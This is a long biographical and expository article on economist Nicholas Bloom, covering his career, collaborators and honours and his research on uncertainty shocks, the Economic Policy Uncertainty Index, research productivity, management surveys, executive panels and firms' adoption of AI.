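# Nicholas Bloom: the career and research of an economist of productivity, management and innovation

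## From the Institute for Fiscal Studies to Stanford: education, posts, collaborators and honours

Nicholas Bloom (born in London on 5 May 1973) is a British-American economist and the William D. Eberle Professor of Economics at Stanford University. Much of his research concerns uncertainty, particularly how firms handle hiring and investment when the future suddenly becomes harder to predict. He also measures management practices, such as how an organisation monitors its work, sets targets, and rewards and promotes its people, and studies how far they explain why some firms and countries have higher productivity (output per unit of input) than others. He has also studied innovation, including what encourages companies to do research and whether a given amount of research still yields as much as it once did. The public probably knows him best for his studies of working from home, which he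 began years before the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Education and the London years

Bloom took a BA in economics at Fitzwilliam College, Cambridge, in 1994 and an MPhil in economics at St Peter's College, Oxford, in 1996, according to his curriculum vitae, *Nicholas Bloom* (2023). His first-class degree at Cambridge earned him funding for Oxford. In a 2017 podcast, the Mercatus Center's *Nick Bloom on Economic Uncertainty and the Productivity Slowdown*, he recalled that after Oxford he planned to make money rather than become an academic. He applied to investment banks, consultancies and even, in what he later called an insane idea, an IT help desk.

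Bloom enjoyed his interview at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute that specialises in tax and public spending, far more than his others because the interviewers talked about economics. In 1996 the pay gap between the IFS and finance was still small enough that he could take the job without much sacrifice.

He had handled research data once before, for a project about patents during an unpaid summer internship at the now-defunct Department of Trade and Industry. He traced his interest in innovation to that project in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, *Nicholas Bloom on Management, Productivity, and Scientific Progress (Ep. 102)* (2020).

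Bloom came to his doctorate through his job at the IFS, which encouraged its staff to take part-time PhDs at University College London (UCL). He enrolled about nine months after he joined the institute, and has called himself "an accidental PhD student". John Van Reenen and Richard Blundell advised him, and he finished in 2001 with a thesis on "Real options, uncertainty and investment". A real option is the value a firm gets from being able to wait before it commits its money. He had started with adjustment costs, the cost of changing course, and moved towards uncertainty partly because he noticed that adjustment costs bored his friends.

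Bloom credits the IFS for his taste in questions. Its economists worked on what he calls "pub economics", questions friends could argue about over a drink, such as how to raise a country's growth rate. They were also thoroughly empirical at a time when the profession was less so. They specialised in panel data, which follow the same firms or people over many years. Panel data let a researcher compare a firm with its own past as well as with other firms, which may differ from it in unrecorded ways. Bloom says he was lucky to be there when the method was on the rise.

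The small size of the UCL programme also helped. Bloom remembers five or six students in his year, compared with about 25 a year at Stanford now, so he could work directly with senior people such as Blundell, Van Reenen, Rachel Griffith and Steve Bond. All four later became his co-authors. When Cowen asked whether the top five American graduate schools were overrated, Bloom said they recruit by far the best students, so it is hard to tell how much the schools themselves add. He suspected they add something.

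In 2001 the IFS lent him to HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, where he advised on business tax until 2002. In *Nicholas Bloom*, a 2014 interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he told Haltom that politicians there had to be seen to respond to bad news because the press and public would otherwise accuse them of not caring. So they often acted on partial information or hurried ideas, he said, when it would have been better to stay calm and do nothing. One adviser's impression from a short posting proves little about governments in general, but it does show why he later studied whether governments can make a recession worse by making their policies hard to predict.

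He then left research and worked from 2002 to 2003 as a consultant in the London office of McKinsey & Company, serving industrial and retail clients. He was struck by how differently companies were run and how closely those differences seemed to be related to performance, a subject economists had mostly ignored.

Bloom has a mixed view of consulting. He told Cowen that on one project, the head of the division already seemed to know what to do, and the consultants were there partly to supply evidence she could show her staff. On another, for a retailer, a colleague who had spent three or four years at Toyota walked around the business and explained which of the carmaker's methods would work there. Bloom found this extremely valuable because the improvements looked obvious only after someone had pointed them out. He told Haltom that this period formed his interest in management.

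Bloom returned to academic life in 2003, when Van Reenen, by then at the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics (LSE), did him a favour and took him back. The CV lists the post as Research Fellow, but Bloom remembers his title as research officer and the work as that of "a souped-up RA" (research assistant). He began the two lines of research that made his name, on management and on uncertainty. The management research led to a third, on working from home. He told Fox, in *Are Workers More Productive at Home*, that he started looking at the subject in 2004, after his work on management had drawn his attention to "being-nice-to-people practices" such as maternity leave.

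Bloom told Conversations with Tyler that leaving a doctorate for a job outside universities "probably, on average, is not a good path", and he attributes his own case to circumstance and good luck. Part of the luck was timing. He took up uncertainty during the Great Moderation, the long calm before the 2008 financial crisis, when few economists were paying much attention to business cycles. The crisis then created wide interest in uncertainty. His caution about the route seems right, if only because interviews with professors leave out the people who left for consulting and never returned to academia.

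### Stanford, SIEPR and the NBER

Stanford's economics department hired Bloom as an assistant professor in 2005. The career summary attached to the Richmond interview lists him at the LSE until 2006, but his CV and his page on the Stanford Graduate School of Business website both list him at Stanford from 2005. He became an associate professor with tenure in 2009 and a full professor in 2012, and has held the Eberle chair since 2015. He is also a professor by courtesy at the business school, where he taught an MBA elective on management practices from 2009 to 2015. His undergraduate course is called "The Modern Firm".

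Bloom has been a senior fellow of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) since 2012 and joined its steering committee in 2015. SIEPR brings together economists from across the university and tries to bring their research to state, national and international policymakers. It has also co-sponsored the Remote Work Conference, an annual research meeting that Bloom helped to start in 2022. On his website, he invited papers for the 2026 conference, at Stanford from 28 to 30 October.

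His other institutional base is the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). NBER's *The Reporter* (2026) describes it as a private, nonprofit organisation, founded in 1920, that studies the American economy quantitatively. Its researchers mostly hold university posts and circulate their findings as NBER working papers, often long before a journal publishes them. Bloom tries to scan every title and abstract in the weekly email of new papers.

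Bloom has been an NBER affiliate since 2006. NBER's *Nicholas Bloom* lists him in four research programmes: productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship; monetary economics; economic fluctuations and growth; and development economics. He has co-directed the productivity programme since 2011. It covers what determines productivity in single firms and in the whole economy, including patenting and the creation of new companies. Zvi Griliches, a Harvard economist who pioneered the measurement of innovation, founded the programme. Bloom met him only once but counts him among his main influences.

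Bloom currently co-directs NBER's *Productivity, Innovation, and Entrepreneurship* programme with Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School, according to the programme's web page. He is also a senior fellow at SIEPR and holds the Eberle chair, according to SIEPR's *Nicholas Bloom*.

Outside Stanford and the NBER, he co-directed research programmes on firms at two development-economics networks, the International Growth Centre (2011 to 2018) and the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (2018 to 2022). He sat on the executive committee of the American Economic Association, the main US professional body for economists, from 2016 to 2020. He was one of its vice presidents in 2024, according to SIEPR's *Awards & Appointments*. He has been an associate editor of *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* since 2012.

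### Collaborators

Of the 36 main papers on his March 2023 CV, Bloom wrote only one alone. Van Reenen co-wrote 18 of them, which cover nearly all of Bloom's research topics: tax credits for research, patents, investment under uncertainty, the management of factories, schools and hospitals, and the falling productivity of research. Their first joint papers appeared in 2002, just after Bloom finished his doctorate. Few people, if any, have shaped Bloom's career as much as Van Reenen, who also supervised his thesis and brought him out of consulting.

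Raffaella Sadun, an economist at Harvard Business School, co-wrote seven of the 36. With Bloom and Van Reenen she developed the World Management Survey, which scores how well organisations in many countries are run. Much of her joint work with them is about how firms divide authority between headquarters and local managers.

Steven Davis, a later collaborator, was a professor at the University of Chicago in 2011 when he and Bloom got talking over beer at a Boston hotel during an NBER meeting, according to SIEPR's *Two beers, a pandemic, and a workplace revolution*. They wondered how to measure uncertainty. This eventually led to the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which counts newspaper articles and which they published with Scott Baker in 2016. When the pandemic began, they were already running a monthly survey of business executives with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and they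 added questions about working from home. Davis moved to Stanford's Hoover Institution, a policy research centre, in 2023. In a Hoover Institution conversation, he said he had tried to count the other people on their joint projects and had got past a dozen.

Baker was one of Bloom's doctoral students and was still at Stanford when work on the index began. He left for Northwestern University in 2014. Jose Maria Barrero, another former student, joined the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México in 2019. In 2020 Bloom and Davis recruited him to help design and run a monthly survey of American workers, and the three have written together about remote work since.

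Several other students co-wrote well-known papers with Bloom. Max Floetotto, Itay Saporta-Eksten and Stephen Terry worked with him on uncertainty and recessions, Michael Webb on research productivity, and Zhichun Jenny Ying on the home-working experiment at a Chinese travel agency. John Roberts, a senior economist at Stanford's business school who died in 2026, also co-wrote the studies of that experiment and an earlier one in Indian textile mills.

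Most of Bloom's co-authors work outside Stanford. He usually meets them in person first, often in the half-hour conversations economists have when visiting another department to give a talk. He reads up on each person for 20 or 30 minutes beforehand. A paper on uncertainty and corporate finance began this way, in Xiaoji Lin's office at Ohio State University, and Bloom doubts it would have happened over video. When Cowen asked what he would work on next, Bloom guessed that a bright graduate student would suggest a topic.

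### Honours

"The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks" (2009), the only paper on that list that Bloom wrote alone, won him the Frisch Medal in 2010. The Econometric Society awards the medal every two years for an applied article published in its journal *Econometrica* in the previous five years. In the society's *2010 Frisch Medal Award*, the judges cited the paper's evidence that jumps in stock-market volatility matter for hiring and investment, and its model of firms that often do best to wait. Blundell, one of Bloom's two thesis advisers, chaired the three-person committee. The other members were David Card and Lars Peter Hansen, who both later won the Nobel prize in economics.

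Bloom won the 2012 Bernácer Prize, which promotes economic research in Europe. The citation in the Bernácer Prize's *Prize winners* covers his work on the effects of policy and economic uncertainty on business cycles and on "the determinants of good management practices". Vítor Constâncio, then vice-president of the European Central Bank, presented the prize in Madrid. In his speech, *2012 Bernácer prize award ceremony in honour of Nicholas Bloom* (Constâncio, 2013), he explained that both subjects matter to a central banker because the research on uncertainty helped to explain the long slump after 2007 and the research on management bore on Europe's growth and competitiveness.

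In 2013, Bloom became a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which elects people for their work as a whole. His other awards include a Sloan Research Fellowship (2008), a National Science Foundation Career Award (2009), the Kauffman Medal and the European Investment Bank's prize (both 2014), and the Schumpeter Prize (2019).

By 2022 Bloom was also receiving honours for his work on working from home. A Guggenheim Fellowship that year supported his research on it, along with management and uncertainty, according to SIEPR's *Nicholas Bloom awarded Guggenheim Fellowship*. The Guggenheim Foundation's online profile, *Nicholas Bloom*, is almost entirely about remote work. It mentions that he has consulted with hundreds of chief executives and managers, and that *Fortune* magazine called him the "Prophet of working from home". The news company Bloomberg also included him in that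 year's Bloomberg 50 list of influential people for his advice on the subject.

In 2025 the data company Clarivate named him a Citation Laureate. Its analysts look for researchers whose work other scholars cite exceptionally often and whom they consider "of Nobel class", according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Nicholas Bloom selected as 2025 Citation Laureate in Economics*. Clarivate's *Citation Laureates 2025 in Economics* commends him only for analysing how economic and political uncertainty affects investment, employment and growth, not for his research on management or remote work. The other economists Clarivate chose that year were David Autor, Lawrence Katz, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan.

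Bloom's only new distinction for 2026 is as a Distinguished Fellow of the Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina (Kenan Institute, *Nicholas Bloom*). The NBER's spring 2026 round-up of prizes to affiliates lists only the Clarivate award for him (NBER, 2026).

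## Models and published records: uncertainty and innovation

Bloom did much of his research on uncertainty and innovation with records that already existed: company accounts, share prices, newspaper archives, patents.

### Why uncertainty makes firms wait

Suppose a project costs 100 and the firm can't get the money back once it has spent it. Next year the project will turn out to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal chance. That averages 110, so a firm that invests today gains 10 on average. A firm that waits to find out will invest only in the good case, so it has an equal chance of gaining 50 or nothing, which is worth 25 on average. A gain next year is worth somewhat less than a gain today, but the discount would have to be enormous to turn 25 into 10, so the firm should wait.

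Suppose instead that the two possible payoffs are 115 and 105. The average is still 110, and investing today still gains 10. But waiting also gains only 10 (half of 15 plus half of 5), because the firm would invest whatever it learned. With any discounting, it invests today. Only the spread of outcomes differs between the two cases, which is why Bloom treats an uncertainty shock as separate from ordinary bad news.

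Waiting is better only because the firm avoids the loss in the bad outcome. In the first case, it avoids a loss of 30 half the time, which is worth 15, the gap between 25 and 10. If the good payoff were 200 instead of 150, both strategies would be worth 25 more and the gap would still be 15.

It also depends on adjustment costs. If the firm could resell its equipment for the full 100 after bad news, it would lose nothing by investing today. Real equipment rarely resells for its full price. In *Fluctuations in Uncertainty*, a review of the field, Bloom (2013) cites estimates that adjustment costs for investment are roughly half the value of the capital. For hiring, he puts recruitment, training and severance pay at about 10% to 20% of annual wages.

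The argument for waiting doesn't apply when a decision is cheap to reverse. Part-time workers are usually cheap to hire and dismiss, and Bloom notes that firms often switch to them in recessions. It also doesn't apply when firms are racing to enter a market. Anyone who wanted to sell books online in the mid-1990s, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, had to be early.

### The 2009 model

*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009), which won him the Frisch Medal, examined what happens when all the firms in an economy face this choice at once. Bloom first identified 17 jumps in US stock-market volatility between 1962 and 2008, including those around the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the attacks of 11 September 2001. After such a jump, industrial production typically fell by about 1% within four months, then recovered and rose above its trend. He controlled for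 the level of share prices, so a falling market alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The model consists of many production units, which might be factories or divisions of a company. Each one faces "business conditions", a single number *A* that combines demand and productivity. Leaving out some detail, it moves from month to month like this:

$$A_t = A_{t-1}(1 + \sigma_{t-1} W_t)$$

*W* is a random draw that averages zero, and σ sets the size of the surprises. σ has only two values, and the high one is twice the low one. An uncertainty shock is a switch to the high value. It happens about every three years and has a half-life of two months. Since *W* still averages zero, the shock contains no bad news about the average outcome.

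Hiring, firing, buying and reselling all carry adjustment costs, so a unit doesn't respond to every small change. It hires when conditions are good enough, fires when they are bad enough, and does nothing in between. When σ doubles, this zone of inaction widens. Bloom calculated that, after such a doubling, wages would have to fall temporarily by 25% to leave a unit's hiring decision unchanged, and interest rates by seven percentage points to leave its investment decision unchanged. Ordinary stimulus should therefore work poorly just after a shock.

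Bloom ran the simulation 25,000 times, with 1,000 units each time, and averaged the results. Output falls 1% to 2% below trend after about three months, returns to trend around month six and then overshoots. Employment takes a similar path. Workers keep leaving their jobs, at 10% a year in the model, and most units don't replace them for a few months, then catch up.

The overshoot comes from the bigger good and bad surprises that the shock brings, since postponed hiring alone should only return firms to where they would have been. Growth and staff departures leave more units close to the point of hiring than to the point of firing, so bigger surprises in both directions produce more hiring than firing for a while.

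Productivity growth also falls, although no individual unit becomes less productive. Normally the more productive units expand and the less productive ones shrink, and this shift accounts for most productivity growth in the model. Much of this shift stops during the pause.

The simulated path matches the historical one well in size and timing. For convenience, though, the model assumes that no firm enters or closes and that wages and prices don't respond to the shock. Bloom tested the second assumption by feeding in the falls in interest rates, prices and wages that had followed actual jumps in volatility, and the short-run results barely changed. Bloom, Floetotto and colleagues (2012) went further in *Really Uncertain Business Cycles* by using a general-equilibrium model, in which prices and wages respond to the decisions of firms and households.

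Timing seems to be the bigger limitation. In the model, a shock that fades within months produces a short, sharp recession with a quick rebound. The recession under way when the 2009 paper appeared was long, and the recovery was slow. The model can account for that only if the uncertainty itself persists.

### The Economic Policy Uncertainty Index

Stock-market volatility is a poor guide to uncertainty about government policy, which Bloom already suspected mattered. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress spent months debating tax incentives for business investment. Bloom suggested that the debate may have been counterproductive, because it gave firms a reason to delay investing until they knew the result.

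To measure such uncertainty, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, turned to newspapers. They build the US index in five steps:

1. For every month since January 1985, they count the articles in each of ten leading newspapers that contain at least one word from each of three groups. The first is "economy" or "economic", and the second is "uncertainty" or "uncertain". The third is a set of policy terms: "regulation", "deficit", "legislation", "Congress", "White House" and "Federal Reserve".
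2. They divide the count by the total number of articles in that paper that month, since papers grow and shrink.
3. They divide each paper's series by its own standard deviation for 1985 to 2009, so that a paper with erratic coverage doesn't dominate.
4. They average the ten papers.
5. They rescale the result so that its average for 1985 to 2009 is 100.

Because a word count can misclassify articles, teams of students checked this one by reading 12,009 articles published between 1900 and 2012. Using a 65-page guide, they judged whether each article discussed uncertainty about economic policy. Baker and colleagues used the students' judgements to choose the policy terms, trying about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidates and keeping the one with the lowest error rate. They left out "tax" because it let in too many irrelevant articles, such as a bond-market report that mentioned tax-exempt securities.

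They then compared an index based on the students' readings with the computer's version and found a quarterly correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also split the ten newspapers into the five most Republican and the five most Democratic by their choice of words. The two groups' indexes had a correlation of 0.92, so political slant doesn't seem to distort the index much. The index's correlation with the VIX, a standard measure of expected stock-market volatility, was lower, at 0.58, which is about what one would hope for, since the two measure related but different things.

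The partial government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 show that the index measures more than the volume of political news. They led to more than 8,000 articles, but only 1% of these mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike.

The students in the audit read only articles that already contained the economy and uncertainty words, so they could not find relevant articles that lacked them. They also could not tell whether newspapers reflect what businesses worry about. Surveys that ask firms about their own uncertainty, which Bloom took up later, are a better check on that. The news itself is also lopsided, as only 5% of the articles that the students marked as relevant were mainly about uncertainty going down.

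Baker and colleagues looked for evidence that policy uncertainty does harm by comparing firms that depend heavily on government purchases with firms that don't. When their index of policy uncertainty rises, the dependent firms cut investment and slow their hiring by more, even after allowing for the VIX. For the economy as a whole, a rise as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 foreshadows falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. They don't claim that policy uncertainty necessarily causes these economy-wide falls, since governments change policy in response to the economy.

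Baker, Bloom and Davis's monthly news-based *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* has been high in 2026. It rose from 290 in December 2025 to 387 in January, nearly four times its 1985–2009 average, though the January figure came out before the month had ended. Their *Global Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, a weighted average for 20 countries, fell from 446 in March to 242 in July. The daily version of their *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States* rose from 195 on 4 September to 710 on 6 September, then fell to 264 on 8 September. The peak came on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, when newspapers tend to publish less, so it may be largely noise.

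### How much did uncertainty worsen the Great Recession?

Bloom estimates that the Great Recession would have been about a third smaller without the rise in uncertainty. US output shrank by 1.45% a year over 2008 and 2009 instead of growing at its earlier 3.1%, which left it about 9% below trend. In the 2009 paper, an average volatility shock cut output by about 1%, and the 2008 shock was about three times the average size. Bloom therefore attributes about three of the nine percentage points to uncertainty. Simulations with the later model, in which an average recessionary shock cuts output by 1.3%, support a similar estimate.

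These calculations assume that a shock three times as large does roughly three times the damage, and nobody had a comparable shock to test that on. Bloom calls the calculations rough and thinks the housing and financial crises mattered more. He is even less sure about the effect of policy uncertainty alone, which he said accounted for 10% to 20% of the recession but called "a pretty wild guess".

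Recessions also create uncertainty, which makes the one-third figure hard to interpret. According to Bloom, firms trade less in a recession and so learn less about the market, forecasters have little experience of slumps, and governments try unfamiliar policies. When the Richmond Fed put the objection to him, he replied that causation "runs both ways," with uncertainty deepening a recession, which then creates more uncertainty.

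That answer is sensible, but if the slump produced part of the uncertainty, then the housing and financial crises ultimately caused that part of the damage. The one-third figure may still be right about what would have happened if uncertainty had stayed flat, but it probably overstates the effect of uncertainty as an independent cause.

Tyler Cowen raised a different problem on Conversations with Tyler in 2020, which was that the economy had done fine until Covid even though policy under Donald Trump had been wildly unpredictable. Bloom replied that growth had been no higher or lower than in Barack Obama's second term. He thought Trump's corporate tax cuts had helped, the uncertainty had hurt, and the two effects had roughly cancelled out. He added that policy had also been uncertain under Obama, for example because of fights over the debt ceiling, and that physical investment under Trump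 was "not great" even before the pandemic.

This reply is weak because almost any growth rate would fit it, given a suitable offsetting force. The comparison between firms that do and don't depend on government is much better evidence, since both kinds operate under the same president and tax law. *Why Has Global Trade Remained Resilient Despite High Trade Policy Uncertainty?*, which Qin (2026) wrote for the Federal Reserve, examines a similar puzzle about trade.

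### Who benefits from research

Research may be an exception to the rule that uncertainty discourages spending. A drug company can lose no more than it spends on developing a drug, but its possible profit has no such limit, so a wider range of outcomes can make developing the drug more attractive. Bloom cites evidence that firms facing more uncertainty cut investment and hiring but increase research and development. He therefore leaves open how uncertainty affects long-run growth.

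Other companies can learn from a firm's research if they work on similar technology, but may lose customers because of it if they sell similar products. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Mark Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these two effects by measuring how close US firms were to one another in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the markets where they sold. They also used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter how much a firm spends on research for reasons that have little to do with its prospects.

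The learning effect was much larger. They estimated the return to society at about 55% and the return to the firm that pays for the research at about 21%. A firm that considers only its own return will therefore turn down a lot of research that would be worth doing for everyone else, which is the usual argument for subsidising R&D.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

High returns to research don't mean that the returns are holding up. Bloom, Charles Jones, Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

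growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If growth stays the same while research effort rises, research productivity must have fallen. The best-known example from Bloom and his co-authors is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. The pace held for about half a century, but they estimate that it came to need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to 1/18 of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7% a year over about four decades.

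A single field can't show whether research productivity is falling across the economy, because any one technology eventually runs out of easy improvements. Bloom gave the example of the wheel on Conversations with Tyler. Progress in a field can also speed up for a time, as it did against cancer in the 1980s and 1990s. Growth depends on whether new fields arrive quickly enough to make up for old ones, and Bloom concludes that in the United States they haven't since the 1950s. Research productivity in the whole economy has fallen by about 5% a year. At that rate it halves every 13 or 14 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

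Bloom offers several explanations. Researchers train for longer because there is more to learn before they reach the frontier. Projects increasingly need teams from several disciplines, and regulation adds costs, some of them worthwhile. He also points out that the government funded about two-thirds of American R&D in the 1960s and private firms one-third, and that the shares have since reversed. Firms concentrate more on development than on basic research, although basic research probably has wider benefits.

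Cowen objected that if scientists were really becoming 5% less effective every year, their pay should be falling, and it has mostly risen. But research productivity here means percentage growth per unit of effort, and 1% of a large economy is worth far more than 1% of a small one, so a scientist can contribute a smaller percentage and still be worth a higher salary. Cowen's other objection, that ideas cross borders and public research spending worldwide has gone up, is harder to answer. Bloom said knowledge spreads more easily within a country than between countries, but admitted that counting foreign research makes the puzzle worse.

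In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as their number grew. If the most able people were already doing research, each wave of newcomers adds less than a headcount suggests, and some of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from lower average ability rather than from ideas becoming harder to find. This probably explains part of the decline but not all of it. For ability alone to account for the fall in research productivity behind Moore's law, the average chip researcher would need to be one-eighteenth as able as in the early 1970s.

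*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort and colleagues, disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of US firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher rose, while the relationship between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patents weakened. If they are right, the estimated 5% annual fall in research productivity reflects a slowdown that began outside research.

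Much depends on whether patents are a good measure of ideas. Firms can patent more because the law or their legal strategy has changed, although Fort and colleagues also looked at high-quality patents and found little sign of a general decline there. Their results seem to weaken the economy-wide figure. They seem to weaken the Moore's law case less, because it measures the number of transistors on a chip, and slow growth in the rest of the economy can't affect that calculation.

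When Cowen asked on Conversations with Tyler in 2020 where progress had not slowed, Bloom named AI first, though he said he was going by company valuations and had no deep insight. He was describing progress within AI, and did not predict whether AI would reverse the decline by making other research more productive. He also explained why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners had to replace tall buildings designed around a central steam engine, and he thought firms had been similarly slow to reorganise around information technology.

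## Surveys of managers, firms and workers

Company accounts and patents don't show how a firm promotes its staff or what its managers expect to happen next year. To find out, Bloom has had to ask people, and he has spent much of the past two decades working out how to get honest answers.

### The World Management Survey

A factory manager who is asked whether the factory promotes people on merit will almost always say yes. Bloom and Van Reenen designed the World Management Survey to avoid this problem and published the first results in 2007, in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*. Their interviewers, mostly MBA students, telephoned plant managers and discussed 18 practices, from organising production to dismissing people.

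The interviewers ask open questions, such as how the plant tracks its performance, and then ask for examples until they can score the practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For promotion, a firm gets a 1 if it promotes people mainly for long service and a 5 if it actively looks for its best people and develops them. The overall score is an average across the practices.

The managers did not know they were being scored, so they could not aim for a high score. Interviewers did not know how the firm was doing financially, which kept them from scoring profitable firms more generously. Bloom and Van Reenen chose medium-sized firms partly because an interviewer was unlikely to have heard of them. They took the productivity figures from company accounts rather than from managers, who might have exaggerated. Each interviewer scored dozens of firms, so Bloom and Van Reenen could correct for those who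 marked harshly.

As a further check, a different interviewer called a different manager in 64 of the firms. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.73. If both interviews are equally prone to error, roughly a quarter of the variation in scores is noise.

The first sample contained 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, just over half of those the team had approached. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. American firms scored best on average, though every country had a long tail of very badly run firms. Low scores were more common in markets with weak competition and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son. In his 2014 interview with the Richmond Fed, Bloom used Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, to illustrate both points. He suggested that in Italy or India, Walton would have ended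 up with five shops, each run by a son or son-in-law.

Sadun joined the project, and the team extended it to shops, schools and hospitals. By 2014 it covered more than 10,000 organisations. According to Bloom, earlier attempts to compare management across countries had run for only one or two rounds because it is hard to keep the method identical across countries and years.

An American factory at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity is twice as productive as one at the 10th percentile. Bloom estimates that management accounts for about 25% of the productivity differences between US firms, compared with perhaps 10% to 20% for information technology or R&D. He also estimates that management accounts for about a third of the productivity gap between the United States and Europe.

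The estimate rests on a correlation, so "accounts for" does not necessarily mean "causes". Good management may raise productivity, but a productive firm can also better afford training and data systems. An unusually able founder or a well-educated local workforce might produce both good management and high productivity. Hiding the firm's finances from the interviewer removes one source of false correlation, but not these.

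Bloom himself called the measurement of management "narrow and noisy". Random errors in the scores probably make the correlation look weaker than it is. The measurement is narrow because the 18 practices leave out strategy and pricing, for example. If well-run factories also tend to have better strategies, the correlation will partly reflect those strategies rather than the management practices.

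Governments ask Bloom how to improve management. He names five things that seem to help: competition, the rule of law, education, foreign investment and labour rules that let firms dismiss poor performers. But he said in 2014 that he could hardly rank them, let alone estimate how much output a government would gain by spending $100 million on better courts. He thought researchers could find out either by following firms long enough to observe the effects of major reforms or by running experiments, as he did in Indian textile mills.

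The US Census Bureau ran its own version, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which covered 50,000 factories in 2010. Bloom worked with the bureau to repeat it in 2015 so that researchers could track changes.

### Panels of executives

Bloom also wanted a better measure of uncertainty than share prices or newspaper articles, so he turned to surveys of the people who decide whether to hire and invest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run the Survey of Business Uncertainty since 2014 and now gets about 1,000 responses a month from senior executives at US firms. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which Bloom co-founded in August 2016 after the Brexit vote, gets about 2,500.

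Respondents in both panels report sales and employment over the past year and their expectations for the next. The American executives also attach probabilities to different outcomes, so researchers can measure how uncertain each executive is. Each survey can include a few topical questions.

Executives are hard to survey. In *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed in March, Bloom (2026) explained that chief financial officers ignore emails from strangers, while offers of money attract impostors and, increasingly, AI bots. The teams therefore telephone each executive first, confirm who they are and invite them to join an unpaid panel. About 30% agree, which Bloom attributes largely to the central banks' endorsement. The typical firm has around 250 employees, so its chief financial officer is senior but still reachable.

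Executives can misunderstand survey questions. While testing one of the surveys, Bloom visited a single-site food company that was proud of being local. It answered that it was a multinational, because some of its employees came from El Salvador and Mexico. The team changed the question to ask about production facilities abroad.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which Bloom co-wrote, checked ten years of panel survey data against official figures and found that the two rose and fell together. The paper first rescaled the survey data to the same average and spread as the official series, so the match shows that the panels catch booms and slumps, but not that they get the level of growth right.

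They also compared executives' forecasts with their firms' results a year later. Firms that expected faster growth did grow faster, but the slope in the plotted results is only about 0.5, so if one firm forecast sales growth ten percentage points higher than another, its sales typically grew about five points faster. The more extreme forecasts tended to be too extreme.

### Firm Data on AI

Yotzov and colleagues published *Firm Data on AI* in February 2026 and revised it in March. They asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They used the two panels above, as well as one run by Germany's central bank and another run by Macquarie University in Sydney.

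They found that 69% of firms used some form of AI, from 78% in the United States to 59% in Australia. The most common use was generating text (41%). The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

The US figure is far higher than the Census Bureau's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the bureau's business survey, puts AI use at 18% of American firms over the same months. Bloom suspects that the people who fill in Census forms are too junior to know what the rest of the firm is doing. He may be right, but some of the gap comes from how the two surveys count. The 78% figure weights firms by employment, and the Census figure weighted the same way is 32%. The panels also target firms with at least ten employees, which leaves out the smallest. A large gap remains, and neither survey defines "use" precisely enough to resolve it.

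Executives described the effects on jobs and productivity by choosing one of five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. To calculate the average effects, the researchers counted a large change as 7.5% and a small one as 2.5%.

More than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. The average effect on employment was close to zero, and the average gain in productivity was 0.29%. In the Census survey, 95.7% of firms likewise said that AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

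The same executives expected more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, United States | +2.25% | −1.2% |
| Employees, United States | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Most executives still expected no change, with 60% expecting none in productivity. The 12% who expected a gain of more than 5% account for over half of the average, so the forecast depends heavily on the value assigned to that answer. The researchers counted it as 7.5%, and using 10% would have raised the forecast to about 1.7%.

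A 0.7% fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. British executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds of them would come from hiring fewer people. The forecasts leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet.

The employees' answers come from a separate monthly survey of about 3,000 Americans, so the fair comparison is with American executives. Bloom offered two explanations for why the two groups disagree about jobs. Employees may know better, because they do the work while their bosses read about AI in the news. Or employees may think about how AI could help with a marketing job, while executives wonder whether they need a marketing department. Bloom leans slightly towards the second explanation. It seems plausible for employment, since executives decide whom to hire, but less convincing for productivity, because employees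 probably see more of the practical problems.

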